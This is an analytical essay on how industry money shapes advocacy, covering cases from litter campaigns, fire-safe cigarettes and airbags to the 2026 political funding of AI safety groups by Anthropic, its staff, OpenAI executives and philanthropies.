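American drink makers once charged a small deposit on each bottle so that customers would return it to be washed and reused. After the Second World War they switched to disposable cans and bottles, which people often threw away by the roadside. Legislators could ban these containers, require a deposit of a few cents on each one, or ask people not to litter.

In 1953 brewing, soft-drink and packaging companies founded Keep America Beautiful, which became the country's best-known anti-litter group. Its most famous television advertisement ended with the line "People start pollution. People can stop it." The historian Bart Elmore says in BackStory's *Cashing In* that the companies designed the group to deflect blame from themselves. Their money created a new advocate for changing consumer behavior, rather than selecting or steering an independent group. The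 new group's name gave no hint of who had founded it.

Recycling later became a second alternative to deposits. Elmore (2012), in *The American Beverage Industry and the Development of Curbside Recycling Programs, 1950–2000*, argues that drink and can makers used the promise of recycling to fight deposit bills in the 1970s and 1980s. Under kerbside recycling, households sort their containers and local governments usually arrange collection. Deposit laws also require effort from consumers, who must return their containers, but consumers get money back for doing so and companies bear much of the cost and work of running the system.

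Oregon passed the first container deposit law in 1971, and ten states have one today. According to the Container Recycling Institute's *Deposit/Return Systems*, dozens of states considered deposit bills in the 16 years after California passed its law in 1986, but rejected them amid opposition from drink and grocery companies. The institute campaigns for deposits. The companies' lobbying could have defeated many of these bills even if no one had funded a litter campaign.

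Drink companies still pay for recycling. Since 2019 their Every Bottle Back programme has put $30 million into recycling systems and education in 58 communities, according to American Beverage's *America's Beverage Companies Mark 1 Million Recycling Carts Delivered Nationwide* (2025). That is about $2 for each of the 15.3 million people the programme reached. Some recyclers have been wary of such money. The National Recycling Coalition once considered merging with Keep America Beautiful, and Darryl Young, a former board member, told the Honolulu Star-Advertiser that he voted against the merger partly because of the corporate donors' agenda.

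The companies have substantive arguments against deposits, which a recycling charity could make without money from Coca-Cola. They point out that deposits do nothing about yogurt containers or food pouches. According to Waste Dive, some waste companies add that deposits take the most valuable material, such as aluminium cans, out of household recycling bins and make the rest harder to pay for.

Keep America Beautiful, which companies founded and still fund, found that states without deposits on drink containers have about twice as much drink-container litter as states with deposits. An industry-funded group can therefore publish findings its funders dislike, though this takes less effort than campaigning for deposit laws.

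### Drink-driving and breast cancer

Alcohol companies have long urged customers to drink responsibly and choose a designated driver. American distillers founded the Century Council in 1991 to campaign against drunk driving and underage drinking. A designated driver can save lives without reducing the distillers' sales, whereas higher taxes or shorter opening hours would probably reduce sales. Critics argue that the industry's campaigns keep attention on the individual drinker. But the sociologist Joseph Gusfield had already described, in *The Culture of Public Problems* (1981), how Americans treated drunk driving as a fault of individual drivers. He attributed much of this focus to law and culture. The distillers were paying to reinforce it ten years later.

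A focus on drivers does not always suit the alcohol industry either. Mothers Against Drunk Driving, founded in 1980, also blamed drunk drivers, yet it campaigned successfully for a national drinking age of 21, which took away some of the industry's customers.

Screening and research into causes were competing priorities in breast cancer. In 1985, the American Cancer Society and the drug arm of Imperial Chemical Industries launched National Breast Cancer Awareness Month, which promoted mammograms. The company sold a breast cancer drug, and its parent made industrial chemicals. In *Pink Ribbons, Inc.* (2006), Samantha King argues that corporate sponsorship helped to marginalise prevention and environmental causes. Barron Lerner's *The Breast Cancer Wars* (2001) describes how cancer organisations began campaigning for early detection in the early twentieth century. That history makes selection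 the more plausible explanation, since the sponsor chose a cause that doctors already supported. Its money could still have made screening more prominent relative to research on chemicals.

### How well the rival remedies work

The cigarette laws appear to have saved many lives, although estimates of how many differ. *Association between fire-safe cigarette legislation and residential fire deaths* (Yau and Marshall, 2014) compared states before and after their laws took effect, adjusting for demographic differences, and found a 19 percent lower rate of death from all residential fires. According to Occupational Health & Safety's *Real Progress at Curbing Smoking Fires* (2013), the National Fire Protection Association estimated that deaths from smoking fires alone fell 30 percent between 2003 and 2011, while the number of smokers fell only 4 percent.

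These two results are hard to reconcile. If cigarettes caused about a quarter of fire deaths, a 30 percent fall in those deaths would reduce the total by only 7 or 8 percent. A 19 percent fall in the total would mean that the laws had prevented about three-quarters of deaths from cigarette fires. Yau and Marshall may have picked up other improvements from the same period, such as more smoke alarms, so the smaller estimate of 7 or 8 percent is safer.

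The flame-retardant foam did much worse. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission concluded from its studies that California's standard gave no meaningful protection from deadly fires. The standard required bare foam to withstand a small flame for 12 seconds, but the flames from a sofa's burning fabric cover are much larger. Callahan and colleagues report that scientists have also linked some of the chemicals to cancer and developmental problems, though the two biggest US makers say their products are safe and effective. Other changes to furniture did help. The San Jose Mercury News reported that safer furniture and mattresses had reduced cigarette fires, although slowly, because people keep sofas for many years.

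Some of the best evidence on deposits comes from Oregon, which raised its deposit from 5 to 10 cents in 2017. Chambers (2024) reports in *Oregon's Bottle Bill* that the share of containers returned rose quickly from 64 percent to over 82 percent. Chambers works for the cooperative that runs the system, but the comparison is persuasive because it covers the same state before and after the change. Elmore cites a study that found a 35 percent drop in Oregon's roadside litter after the original law. A new law might reduce total litter by less, since drink containers now make up only about 5.6 percent of litter nationwide, according to Keep America Beautiful's count in Resource Recycling (2025).

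The evidence on soda taxes is more modest. Nestle quotes a study that linked Seattle's tax to a small reduction in children's body mass index compared with nearby areas that had no tax. The World Health Organization recommends taxes on sugary drinks but also counts public campaigns for physical activity among its most cost-effective measures. Exercise prevents disease whether or not people drink less soda, so governments have good reason to support it. Coca-Cola's argument is misleading when it presents exercise as a substitute for reducing sugar.

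The World Health Organization's SAFER programme recommends five measures to reduce harm from alcohol: higher prices, limits on availability, limits on advertising, enforcement of drink-driving laws and help for heavy drinkers. It does not include campaigns for responsible drinking. National advertising of that kind, like national anti-litter advertising, is difficult to evaluate because there is seldom an unexposed group for comparison, so weak evidence for these campaigns does not mean that they have no effect.

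### Whether these remedies were popular anyway

Consumer-side remedies appeal to politicians. A lesson on fire safety offends nobody and, as Levin noted, makes fire officials look good. Congress had failed to pass fire-safe cigarette laws since the 1920s, more than half a century before the Tobacco Institute began its grants to fire groups. In 1972 and 1976, it barred the new product safety agency from regulating tobacco. The grants cannot explain these earlier failures, and the industry had other ways to protect itself.

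Soft-drink makers said they adopted throwaway containers because customers no longer wanted to carry bottles back to the shop. Elmore accepts that this was partly true, but adds that the new containers saved companies the cost of collecting and processing returns. People who liked the convenience might well have preferred an anti-litter campaign to a deposit, regardless of who funded the campaign.

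Popularity does not explain the whole pattern well, however. Resource Recycling reports strong support for deposits even in states that do not have them. The cigarette laws passed in every state, including tobacco-growing states, once fire and health groups campaigned for them together. Goldstein, Grant and colleagues credit a broad coalition with winning the law in one tobacco-producing state (*Achieving fire-safe cigarette legislation through coalition-based legislative advocacy*, 2010). Politicians were evidently willing to regulate the product once the groups they trusted on fires no longer disagreed about it.

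The companies expected those groups to matter. In 1984 a Philip Morris executive told colleagues that the industry wanted allies who could "give us access where we don't ordinarily have access ourselves". Companies can waste money on allies, so his remark is evidence only of what they believed. Still, the New York defeat in 1997 and the later victories make it plausible that divisions among fire groups delayed the laws. Cigarette fires killed about 1,000 Americans a year in the late 1990s. If safer cigarettes would have prevented 30 percent of those deaths, each year of delay led to about 300 deaths.

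## When companies pay for campaigns that want stricter rules

Tobacco companies supported rules on flame-retardant furniture because another industry would bear the cost. A company may also want stricter rules because it profits when a product becomes safer, can afford to comply more easily than its rivals, or expects some regulation and prefers a mild version. It can then fund advocacy that nobody else would, though it is unlikely to support remedies that would hurt it.

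### Bootleggers and Baptists

When the economist Bruce Yandle began reviewing proposed federal regulations in 1976, he expected companies to welcome his attempts to remove costly ones, but some were afraid he would succeed. He explained this in his 1983 article *Bootleggers and Baptists* with the example of laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists lobby for these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because the laws shut down their legal competition for a day. Regulators are also content because the laws are easy to administer.

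In Yandle's example, the bootleggers do not give the Baptists money. If they did, they would gladly fund a campaign for Sunday closing but not one for more police raids on illegal stills, though both might reduce drinking. A Baptist group that took their money might keep demanding raids or stop mentioning the stills.

Yandle gave examples of his theory but did not test it. Such examples are easy to find because nearly every rule benefits some company, including companies that did nothing to bring it about. A reassessment, *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), calls the pattern universal but relies on its author's experience in government.

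### Rules that cost rivals more

A company can profit from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule raises its rivals' costs by more. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, work out when this happens in a market with one large company and many small rivals. A new product standard makes the rivals' output more expensive, so they produce less and the price rises. The large company gains if the price rises by more than its own average cost. If it keeps its output unchanged, the condition is

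ΔMC ÷ ΔAC > 1 + ε ÷ ((1 − σ) × ε_s)

where ΔMC is the increase in the rivals' cost of making one more unit, ΔAC is the increase in the large company's average cost, and σ is the large company's market share. The elasticity of demand, ε, is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1 percent, and ε_s is the percentage by which the rivals' output then rises.

Suppose the large company has half the market, ε is 0.5 and ε_s is 1. The right-hand side is then 2, so the price rises by half of the increase in the rivals' costs. A standard that costs the rivals $10 a unit raises the price by $5. The large company gains $3 a unit if complying costs it $2, but loses $1 a unit if complying costs it $6. If customers can switch to alternatives more easily and ε is 2, the price rises by only $2, and the large company breaks even if complying costs it $2 a unit.

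Salop and Scheffman were writing about predatory conduct under antitrust law, but they allow that consumers may be better off at a higher price if demand also rises, as it might when a standard makes a product safer. A company's gain from a rule is therefore not evidence that the rule is bad. It is also weak evidence of the company's motive, which makes it hard to judge why an AI developer such as Anthropic supports AI regulation.

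### Car insurers and the airbag

Car insurers are the best example of industry money adding to the remedies under discussion. Until the 1960s, most Americans who worked on road safety believed that drivers caused almost every accident and that manufacturers already made cars as safe as they could. Their remedies were better roads, stricter policing and more careful driving. *Safety Sells* (Albaum, 2005) describes how doctors and engineers challenged this view by studying the "second collision", in which a person hits the inside of the car. William Haddon, a public health physician, argued that protection works better when it does not depend on people continuing to cooperate.

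Insurers had little to do with this change. Liberty Mutual spent ten years developing safer prototype cars, which manufacturers ignored or derided. Three insurance associations founded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) in 1959, but it at first supported other organisations' work, according to IIHS's *Who we are*. Congress created federal vehicle safety standards in 1966, and Haddon became the first official in charge of them. Insurers made him president of IIHS in 1969, and it became a research organisation.

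Insurers chose Haddon knowing his views, so their money did not change what he asked for. It redirected the institute's work and gave him a place to continue that work outside government. He also influenced his donors. State Farm had been more interested in stronger bumpers, which reduce repair bills, but Haddon convinced its general counsel and safety specialists that automatic protection was better than belts people had to fasten.

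In 1981, the Reagan administration withdrew a rule requiring automatic protection in new cars. Carmakers could have met the rule with airbags or with belts that fastened themselves. State Farm's general counsel persuaded its chief executive to sue, arguing that the rule could save lives and save the company money. In 1983, the Supreme Court unanimously held that the regulator had acted arbitrarily, partly because it had never considered requiring airbags alone.

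In 1984, Transportation Secretary Elizabeth Dole issued a rule that phased in automatic protection from the 1987 model year. The government would drop the requirement if states with two-thirds of the population passed adequate seat belt laws by April 1989. Carmakers could now avoid having to install automatic protection by campaigning for laws that required people to wear seat belts. They founded Traffic Safety Now to lobby for these laws, and top executives from General Motors and Chrysler lobbied state legislators directly (Roos, 2020, *When New Seat Belt Laws Drew Fire*).

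The insurers and their allies wanted both seat belt laws and automatic protection. They pressed for belt laws that would not count towards Dole's threshold, such as laws with fines under $25. California's law included a clause that would revoke it if the federal government counted it towards the threshold. State Farm's law firm had brought that clause into the negotiations. By 1986 more than 20 states had belt laws, but too few of these laws met Dole's criteria, so the requirement for automatic protection survived.

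The carmakers' remedy, belt laws, also worked. In New York, belt use rose from 16 to 57 percent within four months of the state's law, and deaths fell by 19 percent, according to the CDC. The Department of Transportation estimated in 1984 that airbags alone would prevent about 6,190 deaths a year once every car had them. Belt laws in every state would prevent about 6,720 if 70 percent of people wore belts, but only 3,220 if 40 percent did. Since only about one person in eight wore a belt at the time, the insurers had good reason not to rely on belt laws alone.

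The insurers' case for airbags was less certain than their case for automatic protection in general. In an analysis supported by insurers, Yale economist William Nordhaus estimated that the 1977 rule would bring $2.5 billion in net benefits. Henry Grabowski's unsponsored analysis found large benefits from automatic belts but almost none from airbags, because of their cost. Carmakers' warnings about children in the passenger seat also proved partly right, since passenger airbags later harmed some children and small adults. Albaum, whose history is itself part of the insurers' case, was an insurance executive who sat on the institute's board for 18 years. The institute supported his book, and he does not claim to be neutral.

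Insurers stood to pay fewer injury claims while carmakers and car buyers paid for the airbags. But the expected savings took time to appear. State Farm long refused to offer an airbag discount until it had claims data, and in 1988 an affiliate of the institute reported that airbags had made no real difference to insurers' injury costs. Insurers also had to expect that competition would make them pass some of any savings on to customers through lower premiums.

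### An alliance with former opponents

In 1989 insurers and consumer groups founded Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a lobbying coalition. They had recently been on opposite sides of a California referendum on regulating insurance prices. After the insurers lost, some executives wanted to look better to their customers, according to *Insurers Can Be Sentinels for Health and Safety* (Nader, 2023). Insurers also hoped safer cars would slow the rise in insurance costs, the Los Angeles Times reported (*The Nation*, 1989).

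Insurers provide the coalition's money but hold only half the seats on its board. Both halves of the board set its priorities, according to Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *About Advocates* (2009). The document lists stronger roofs, airbags and limits on truck drivers' hours alongside measures on speeding, drink-driving and motorcycle helmets. It also lists stronger bumpers and laws against car theft, which may do more to cut insurers' costs than to prevent road deaths.

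The list omits price regulation, though that would be an odd subject for a road safety group. The consumer groups could pursue it elsewhere, and insurers kept fighting them over it. In 1989 one insurance trade association said it shared consumer advocates' goals on safety, while the lawyer for another said new proposals for insurance reform would raise rates (Los Angeles Times' *Rebellion Against Insurance Firms Grows*).

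Nader quotes an evaluation that credits Advocates' work with saving insurers $773 billion since 1990. At the $2.5 million annual budget he gives, that would be roughly $10,000 saved for every dollar spent. The figure must mostly reflect laws that many other groups also supported, so it cannot show what the insurers' money achieved. Nader is puzzled that Geico and Progressive do not contribute, but both companies benefit from safer cars whether or not they pay. A donor has a stronger reason to pay when a rule raises its rivals' costs, because it gains an advantage over them.

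Insurers' support also had limits. In 1986 Ford asked for several more years in which it could meet the federal requirement with an airbag for the driver and an ordinary belt for the passenger. In return, it offered to put driver airbags in large numbers of cars. The board of IIHS, made up of insurance company and trade association executives, backed the request. Joan Claybrook of Public Citizen and Clarence Ditlow of the Center for Auto Safety opposed it because they thought Ford could do more. The regulator allowed the delay until September 1993. There is little reason to suspect that insurers steered the institute's position, since its president had been sympathetic to the request before the board voted, and a leading Senate supporter of airbags also came to support it. Still, the groups that did not depend on insurers kept pushing for the stricter requirement.

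### The Sierra Club and natural gas

Insurers could support vehicle standards for decades because the standards never applied to them. A gas company that pays for a campaign against coal, however, has to expect that environmentalists may campaign against gas next.

Between 2007 and 2010 the Sierra Club, one of the largest US environmental groups, accepted about $26 million from subsidiaries of Chesapeake Energy, a major gas producer, and from people connected with the company. Much of the money came from Chesapeake's chief executive, Aubrey McClendon, whose personal gifts are not strictly industry funding. The money supported the club's Beyond Coal campaign, which fought new coal-fired power stations and pressed to close old ones. Utilities that burned less coal were likely to burn more gas, so the campaign could hurt coal, Chesapeake's main competitor, without hurting Chesapeake.

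The club was fighting coal plants before the gifts began, so the donor chose a group that already opposed them. The money made closing coal plants a more prominent remedy, but it is harder to judge whether it also held back limits on gas drilling. Carl Pope, then the club's executive director, supported gas as a temporary substitute for coal, while members in some drilling areas wanted the club to oppose hydraulic fracturing. Many environmentalists shared Pope's view at the time because gas emits roughly half as much carbon dioxide as coal when burned. Members could not easily judge whether the money mattered, because the club did not disclose it publicly until 2012.

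Michael Brune replaced Pope as director in 2010. The club then stopped taking the money, turned down millions more, and in 2012 launched a campaign against natural gas. This sequence fits the idea that the gifts had kept the club quiet about gas. But the change of director and growing evidence that drilling leaked methane, a powerful greenhouse gas, could also explain the new campaign. The coal campaign continued, and Michael Bloomberg's foundation pledged $50 million to it in 2011.

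### Two climate coalitions

The US Climate Action Partnership, launched in 2007, brought together companies such as General Electric, Duke Energy and BP's American arm with environmental groups including Environmental Defense and the Natural Resources Defense Council. It campaigned for cap-and-trade, a system in which the government limits total emissions and companies trade permits to emit. The companies contributed mainly political support, so the case is more useful for understanding bargaining with industry than dependence on grants.

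The partnership's detailed 2009 plan called for an 80 percent cut in US emissions by 2050. It also offered companies many free permits at the start and let them use offsets, which are credits for reducing emissions elsewhere. Auctioning all the permits, as Barack Obama had proposed in his presidential campaign, became a less prominent option. So did regulation under the existing Clean Air Act, because the bill that drew on the plan would have restricted the Environmental Protection Agency's power to regulate greenhouse gases. The bill narrowly passed the House in 2009, but the Senate never voted on it.

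Environmental Defense had promoted emissions trading since the 1980s and would almost certainly have supported cap-and-trade anyway. It might have held out for fewer free permits if it had not needed the companies' agreement, although legislators from coal states would probably have demanded similar concessions. The National Wildlife Federation took part in the talks but left the partnership rather than endorse the plan.

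The Climate Leadership Council made the exchange with companies more explicit. Its 2017 plan, which former secretaries of state James Baker and George Shultz helped write, proposed a carbon tax of $40 a ton that would rise over time. The government would pay the revenue to households as equal dividends and charge importers for the carbon in their goods. In return, it would repeal the Clean Power Plan, the Obama administration's rule on power plant emissions, and phase out much of the Environmental Protection Agency's authority over carbon dioxide. The first version would also have ended lawsuits seeking damages from companies for their emissions.

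ExxonMobil, BP, Shell and Total joined as founding members a few months after the council published the plan. This order suggests that the companies chose a plan they already liked, but people who hope to attract oil companies can write a plan that suits them before receiving any money. Like the fire marshals' association, the council had no earlier position to abandon. It dropped the protection from lawsuits in 2019, so it did not need that part of the bargain to survive.

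The council's work increased support for a carbon tax among Republicans and large companies, while presenting lawsuits and regulations as things to give up in exchange. How much the companies wanted the tax is unclear. In 2021 activists secretly recorded an ExxonMobil lobbyist, who said the company's support was a useful talking point because the tax was unlikely to pass. The council then suspended ExxonMobil. A company can gain goodwill by supporting a remedy it never expects to pay for, and advocates may spend years on that remedy instead of one with a better chance. Congress adopted neither cap-and-trade nor a carbon tax, and its main climate law, passed in 2022, relied mostly on subsidies.

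### When the money widens the choice of remedies

A donor's stake determines which remedies it is willing to fund. In the airbag dispute, carmakers and insurers had different interests.

| Remedy | Carmakers | Insurers |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory seat-belt use | Gain, if it replaces an airbag rule | Gain |
| Airbags in every car | Lose | Gain |
| Stronger bumpers | Lose | Gain |
| Control of insurance prices | Little at stake | Lose |

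If carmakers had been the only donors, industry money would have supported only the first remedy. Insurers' money also supported airbags and bumpers. Support for controlling insurance prices had to come from elsewhere, and California's consumer advocates won price controls in 1988 despite the insurers' opposition.

Another donor widens the choice of remedies in this way only if it can fund its own campaign. When donors act separately, a remedy has to benefit only one of them to get industry support, so an extra donor can only add to the list of supported remedies. If they must all agree on a joint platform, each can veto what it dislikes, and an extra donor can only shorten the list. Carmakers and insurers in a single coalition would have agreed on seat-belt laws and little else. The Climate Action Partnership was closer to a joint platform, although its members could also win over a reluctant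 company by compensating it, as they did with free permits.

A donor's stake can also change as a campaign succeeds. Chesapeake gained from closing coal plants, but each closure made gas a larger share of the remaining problem. Such a group needs to be able to leave its donor. The Sierra Club could give up Chesapeake's money and keep its campaign because it had hundreds of thousands of members and could attract other large gifts. The consumer groups on the board of Advocates could also quit the coalition without closing their own organisations.

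IIHS has no such freedom, since insurers founded and fund it. It could still promote airbags for years because its donors expected to gain from them. Dependence on donors is more dangerous when the best remedy would cost them money. An insurer-funded institute would be unlikely to campaign for people to give up driving, which would reduce both crashes and the number of policies insurers could sell.

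## Who pays for AI safety advocacy, and on what terms

In 2026 Anthropic gave $40 million to a group that campaigns for rules on AI developers, including Anthropic itself. Car insurers, by contrast, could fund advocacy for stricter vehicle standards without having to obey them. No other AI developer is known to have given as much to AI safety advocacy. Most of the campaign money, though, comes from others, including developers' employees, labour unions, wealthy individuals and anonymous donors.

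### Anthropic's gifts and the ban on election spending

Two former members of Congress launched Public First Action in late 2025, according to NDTV's *AI Firm Anthropic Donates $20 Million To Support AI Regulation Lobbying*. They wanted to counter Leading the Future, a super PAC network that generally opposes strict rules on AI. Public First Action is a 501(c)(4), so it does not have to name its donors. It has ties to three super PACs, one for Democrats, one for Republicans and one for both.

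Anthropic (2026) announced its first gift of $20 million on 12 February. News coverage that day treated it as election money. Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group backing AI regulation* (2026) reported that the company would spend it "to back U.S. political candidates", and Birnbaum's *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety* gave a similar account. Anthropic had not said this in its announcement, but it had not ruled out election spending either.

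The correction came that spring, when a company spokesperson said Anthropic had barred the group from using the gift to influence federal elections, according to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*. When Anthropic (2026) announced a second $20 million on 21 July, it wrote that neither gift could be used to influence the election of any candidate for federal, state or local office.

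If the ban applied from the start, the February reports were wrong about how the money could be used. The evidence for the ban is Anthropic's own statements. These differ slightly, as the first mentioned only federal elections. A ban limited to those would not have covered the advertisements that Public First Action announced on the day of the first gift, which supported Marsha Blackburn's campaign for governor of Tennessee. Anthropic disclosed the ban only after Transformer asked whether the gift complied with a law against political contributions by government contractors. The company therefore had a legal reason to keep its money out of federal elections, whatever its other motives.

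The ban is less strict in practice than it sounds. Public First Action ran an advertisement saying New Jersey "needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asking voters to call him about AI safeguards. The advertisement may not count as political activity under US tax rules because it did not tell anyone how to vote.

Anthropic's money can also let a group spend more of other donors' money on elections. A 501(c)(4) usually has to keep political activity below half of its total spending. A group with $60 million from donors who allow election spending could therefore spend just under $30 million on elections. If a company then adds $40 million for public education, the group's budget rises to $100 million and its limit to just under $50 million, even though none of the company's money pays for election advertisements. The real limit may be lower, as Transformer points out, so $20 million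 is the most that this gift could add.

Those amounts are close to Public First Action's actual finances. On 30 June the group said it had raised more than $80 million, of which Anthropic had given $20 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). With the second gift, Anthropic's share would be at most about 40 percent. Losing a donor of that size would hurt, but the group could probably survive it. It had also started its campaign before Anthropic's first gift, which suggests that Anthropic chose a group whose positions it already favored, more than it influenced those positions.

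About $60 million of the June total came from donors other than Anthropic. This money is harder to classify because the public cannot identify most of the donors, who could be philanthropists with no stake in AI or employees with shares in an AI developer. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* reports that by the spring, Public First Action had passed at least $5.5 million from unnamed donors to its super PACs, and calls this ironic for a group that wants AI companies to be more transparent.

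Public First Action also works outside elections. In July it began a $15 million project to build support for AI safeguards among conservatives (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*).

### Gifts from Anthropic's staff

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own money to the Public First super PAC, which became public in July (Baeza Garcia, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*, 2026; Sledge, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, 2026). Amodei and five other Anthropic employees gave the super PAC more than $2.2 million in total, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in InternetUA's *Anthropic та OpenAI інвестують майже $30 млн у виборчий процес у США* (2026). The super PAC can spend these gifts on elections, which Anthropic does not allow with the company's money.

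Employees also give directly to candidates, who can choose how to spend the money. By the end of March 2026, Anthropic employees had made 302 such donations worth more than $880,000, according to Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms*. The average was more than $12,500 per donor, which implies about 70 donors. On 3 April, Anthropic registered AnthroPAC, a political committee that its employees fund (crypto.news).

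Anthropic says its employees give as private citizens. They may well have joined the company because they already worried about AI, in which case their gifts would reflect their own views even where these match the company's. But many own Anthropic shares, which gives them a financial interest that an outside donor lacks.

### OpenAI's refusal and its president's money

In contrast, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, told staff in February that the company would not fund super PACs or 501(c)(4)s. He told CNN that OpenAI wanted to keep control of its political spending (Gold, *Why OpenAI says it isn’t spending on Super PACs*). OpenAI can still lobby in its own name.

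OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million to Leading the Future. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose firm invests in OpenAI, gave $25 million each, according to federal filings cited by Gage in *The AI Factions* (2026). In June OpenAI repeated that the Brockmans were acting in a personal capacity and said it did not direct the network and could not see into its operations (Gizmodo). The same month, the Los Angeles Times wrote that OpenAI's global policy chief had reportedly helped conceive the network (*'I got crushed'*, 2026). Both accounts could be true, since a company can stay out of a group that one of its executives helped start.

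Brockman has a large stake in the company's success, however, and an outsider would struggle to tell his political aims from its own.

Many OpenAI employees disagree with Brockman's politics. Leading the Future spent heavily against Alex Bores, a New York candidate for Congress who supported state AI laws. *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s* (Pho and Waldron, 2026) reports that OpenAI's top-donating employees gave hundreds of thousands of dollars to Bores and groups backing him. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reports that Brockman later withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million, partly because of a revolt inside OpenAI.

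That withdrawal is a reason to treat announced totals with care. By the spring, Leading the Future claimed to have raised $125 million but had disclosed only $50 million in donations. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026), Meta planned in February to put $65 million into two political groups for state-level contests. That figure needs the same caution because it is planned spending. Unlike the Brockmans' gift, it would be industry funding.

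### Guardrails Alliance and donors outside the AI companies

Tech workers and unions launched Guardrails Alliance in June 2026 as a $5 million super PAC to oppose candidates backed by the AI industry (Constantin, 2026, *Guardrails Alliance*). Its donors include seven OpenAI employees, who had given more than $215,000 by mid-July (Fearn, 2026, *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President*). By October the super PAC and a linked 501(c)(4) had raised $11.7 million. The seven employees' gifts through mid-July were less than 2 percent of that, though others may have given since.

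Gage also lists two educators' organisations among its funders, the American Federation of Teachers and the American Association of University Professors. Neither earns money from AI models, but both have a stake in the issue because AI could change or replace some of their members' work.

Some individual donors come from outside the AI companies. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, gave $500,000 to the Public First super PACs, and Chris Larsen, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency company Ripple, backs an allied group. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency investment fund, told Curi that he started giving after seeing Leading the Future's early fundraising. He feared candidates would avoid criticising the industry if a rich opponent might punish them for it.

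Cohen gave a similar reason. Industry money therefore seems to have prompted donations to the other side. Donors who give mainly to oppose the industry may also care less about which remedy a group promotes. Those who spoke to Curi said specific policy positions were not their main motivation.

### How much the two sides spent on the midterms

Published totals for the 2026 elections differ widely because they count different things.

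| Source and date | Total | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles Times, 21 June | Over $37m | Spending by the Leading the Future and Public First networks |
| Campaign Legal Center, 29 September | Over $180m | Gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to political groups on either side |
| Curi, 14 October | $48m | Spending by AI safety groups and individual donors |
| Sledge, 29 October | $50.7m | Spending by the same two networks in the primaries alone |
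| Gage, 6 November | $44.4m | Spending by super PACs that favour AI safeguards |
| Gage, 6 November | $27.9m | Spending by super PACs on the industry's side |

The largest figure comes from Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), which argues for tighter campaign finance rules. The figure is larger mainly because it counts all the money that groups received, even if they had not spent it. The report presents all of this money as part of an effort to elect friendly candidates, which does not fit Anthropic's $40 million if the ban holds. Adding the two sides together also hides that they were often opponents. They spent $21.3 million of the $50.7 million in Sledge's count supporting or opposing Bores.

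The $48 million figure is the broadest for the safety side and includes researchers' personal donations, which super PAC totals leave out. Curi does not say who compiled it or whether it counts a gift to a group again when the group spends it. The $44.4 million figure comes from federal spending reports, so it is narrower but easier to check.

On that narrower count, safety super PACs outspent the industry's side by about 60 percent. In the spring, Transformer had expected the reverse and called Public First Action a possible "paper tiger". Leading the Future ended the elections with more than $20 million unspent, so a lack of money did not hold it back.

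Public First Action and Guardrails Alliance had together raised at least $111.7 million by mid-October, assuming neither gave money to the other. That includes the $80 million Public First Action reported in June, $20 million from Anthropic in July and Guardrails Alliance's $11.7 million. The total covers only political advocacy, while AI safety funding as a whole also includes grants for research, safety testing and policy work. Coefficient Giving has been the most important donor for those grants.

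### Coefficient Giving

The grantmaker Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, began as a way for Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, to give away their fortune. It funded AI safety before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, and it also funds work on global health and animal welfare. A comparison in Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* suggests that it has given roughly $4 billion in total across all causes, so its spending on AI safety must be well below that.

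Coefficient Giving has still dominated the field. In October 2025 it acknowledged that it held "a concentrated share of AI safety philanthropic funding" and urged other donors to correct its "blind spots". Many groups have few other places to get the money, which is one of the conditions for dependence in Pfeffer and Salancik's theory. A group may struggle to fund a proposal that Coefficient Giving's staff find unconvincing, even if nobody at an AI company objects to it.

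Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has close personal ties to Anthropic, though its grants are not industry funding. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient Giving's main funder, invested in Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Many people at both organisations have links to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the causes where each dollar does the most good. These ties do not show that Anthropic influences the grants. Coefficient Giving was funding AI safety before Anthropic existed, and staff at the two organisations may agree because they come from the same circles.

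Transformer has a stake in this subject because Coefficient Giving is its main funder. It discloses this in the article and has still published critical reports on Anthropic's gift and Public First Action's secrecy.

Coefficient Giving's money may soon be hard to distinguish from that of developers' employees. Coefficient now invites outside donors who want to give more than $250,000 a year. An Anthropic employee could pay into its AI safety fund, and a group that received a grant from the fund might think the money was Moskovitz's. Longview Philanthropy and the Astralis Foundation offer similar services. Some recipients, including METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, would refuse gifts from developers' employees.

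### The money still to come

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, and the company was worth a record $1.5 trillion, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. A listing makes it easier for owners to sell their shares, and much of this fortune is meant for charity. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth.

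In March, Transformer used a Forbes estimate that each co-founder held about 1.8 percent of the company. Together they would hold 12.6 percent, and 80 percent of that is about 10 percent of the company. That stake was worth about $38 billion at February's $380 billion valuation and would be worth about $150 billion at $1.5 trillion, or somewhat less if the company has issued new shares since.

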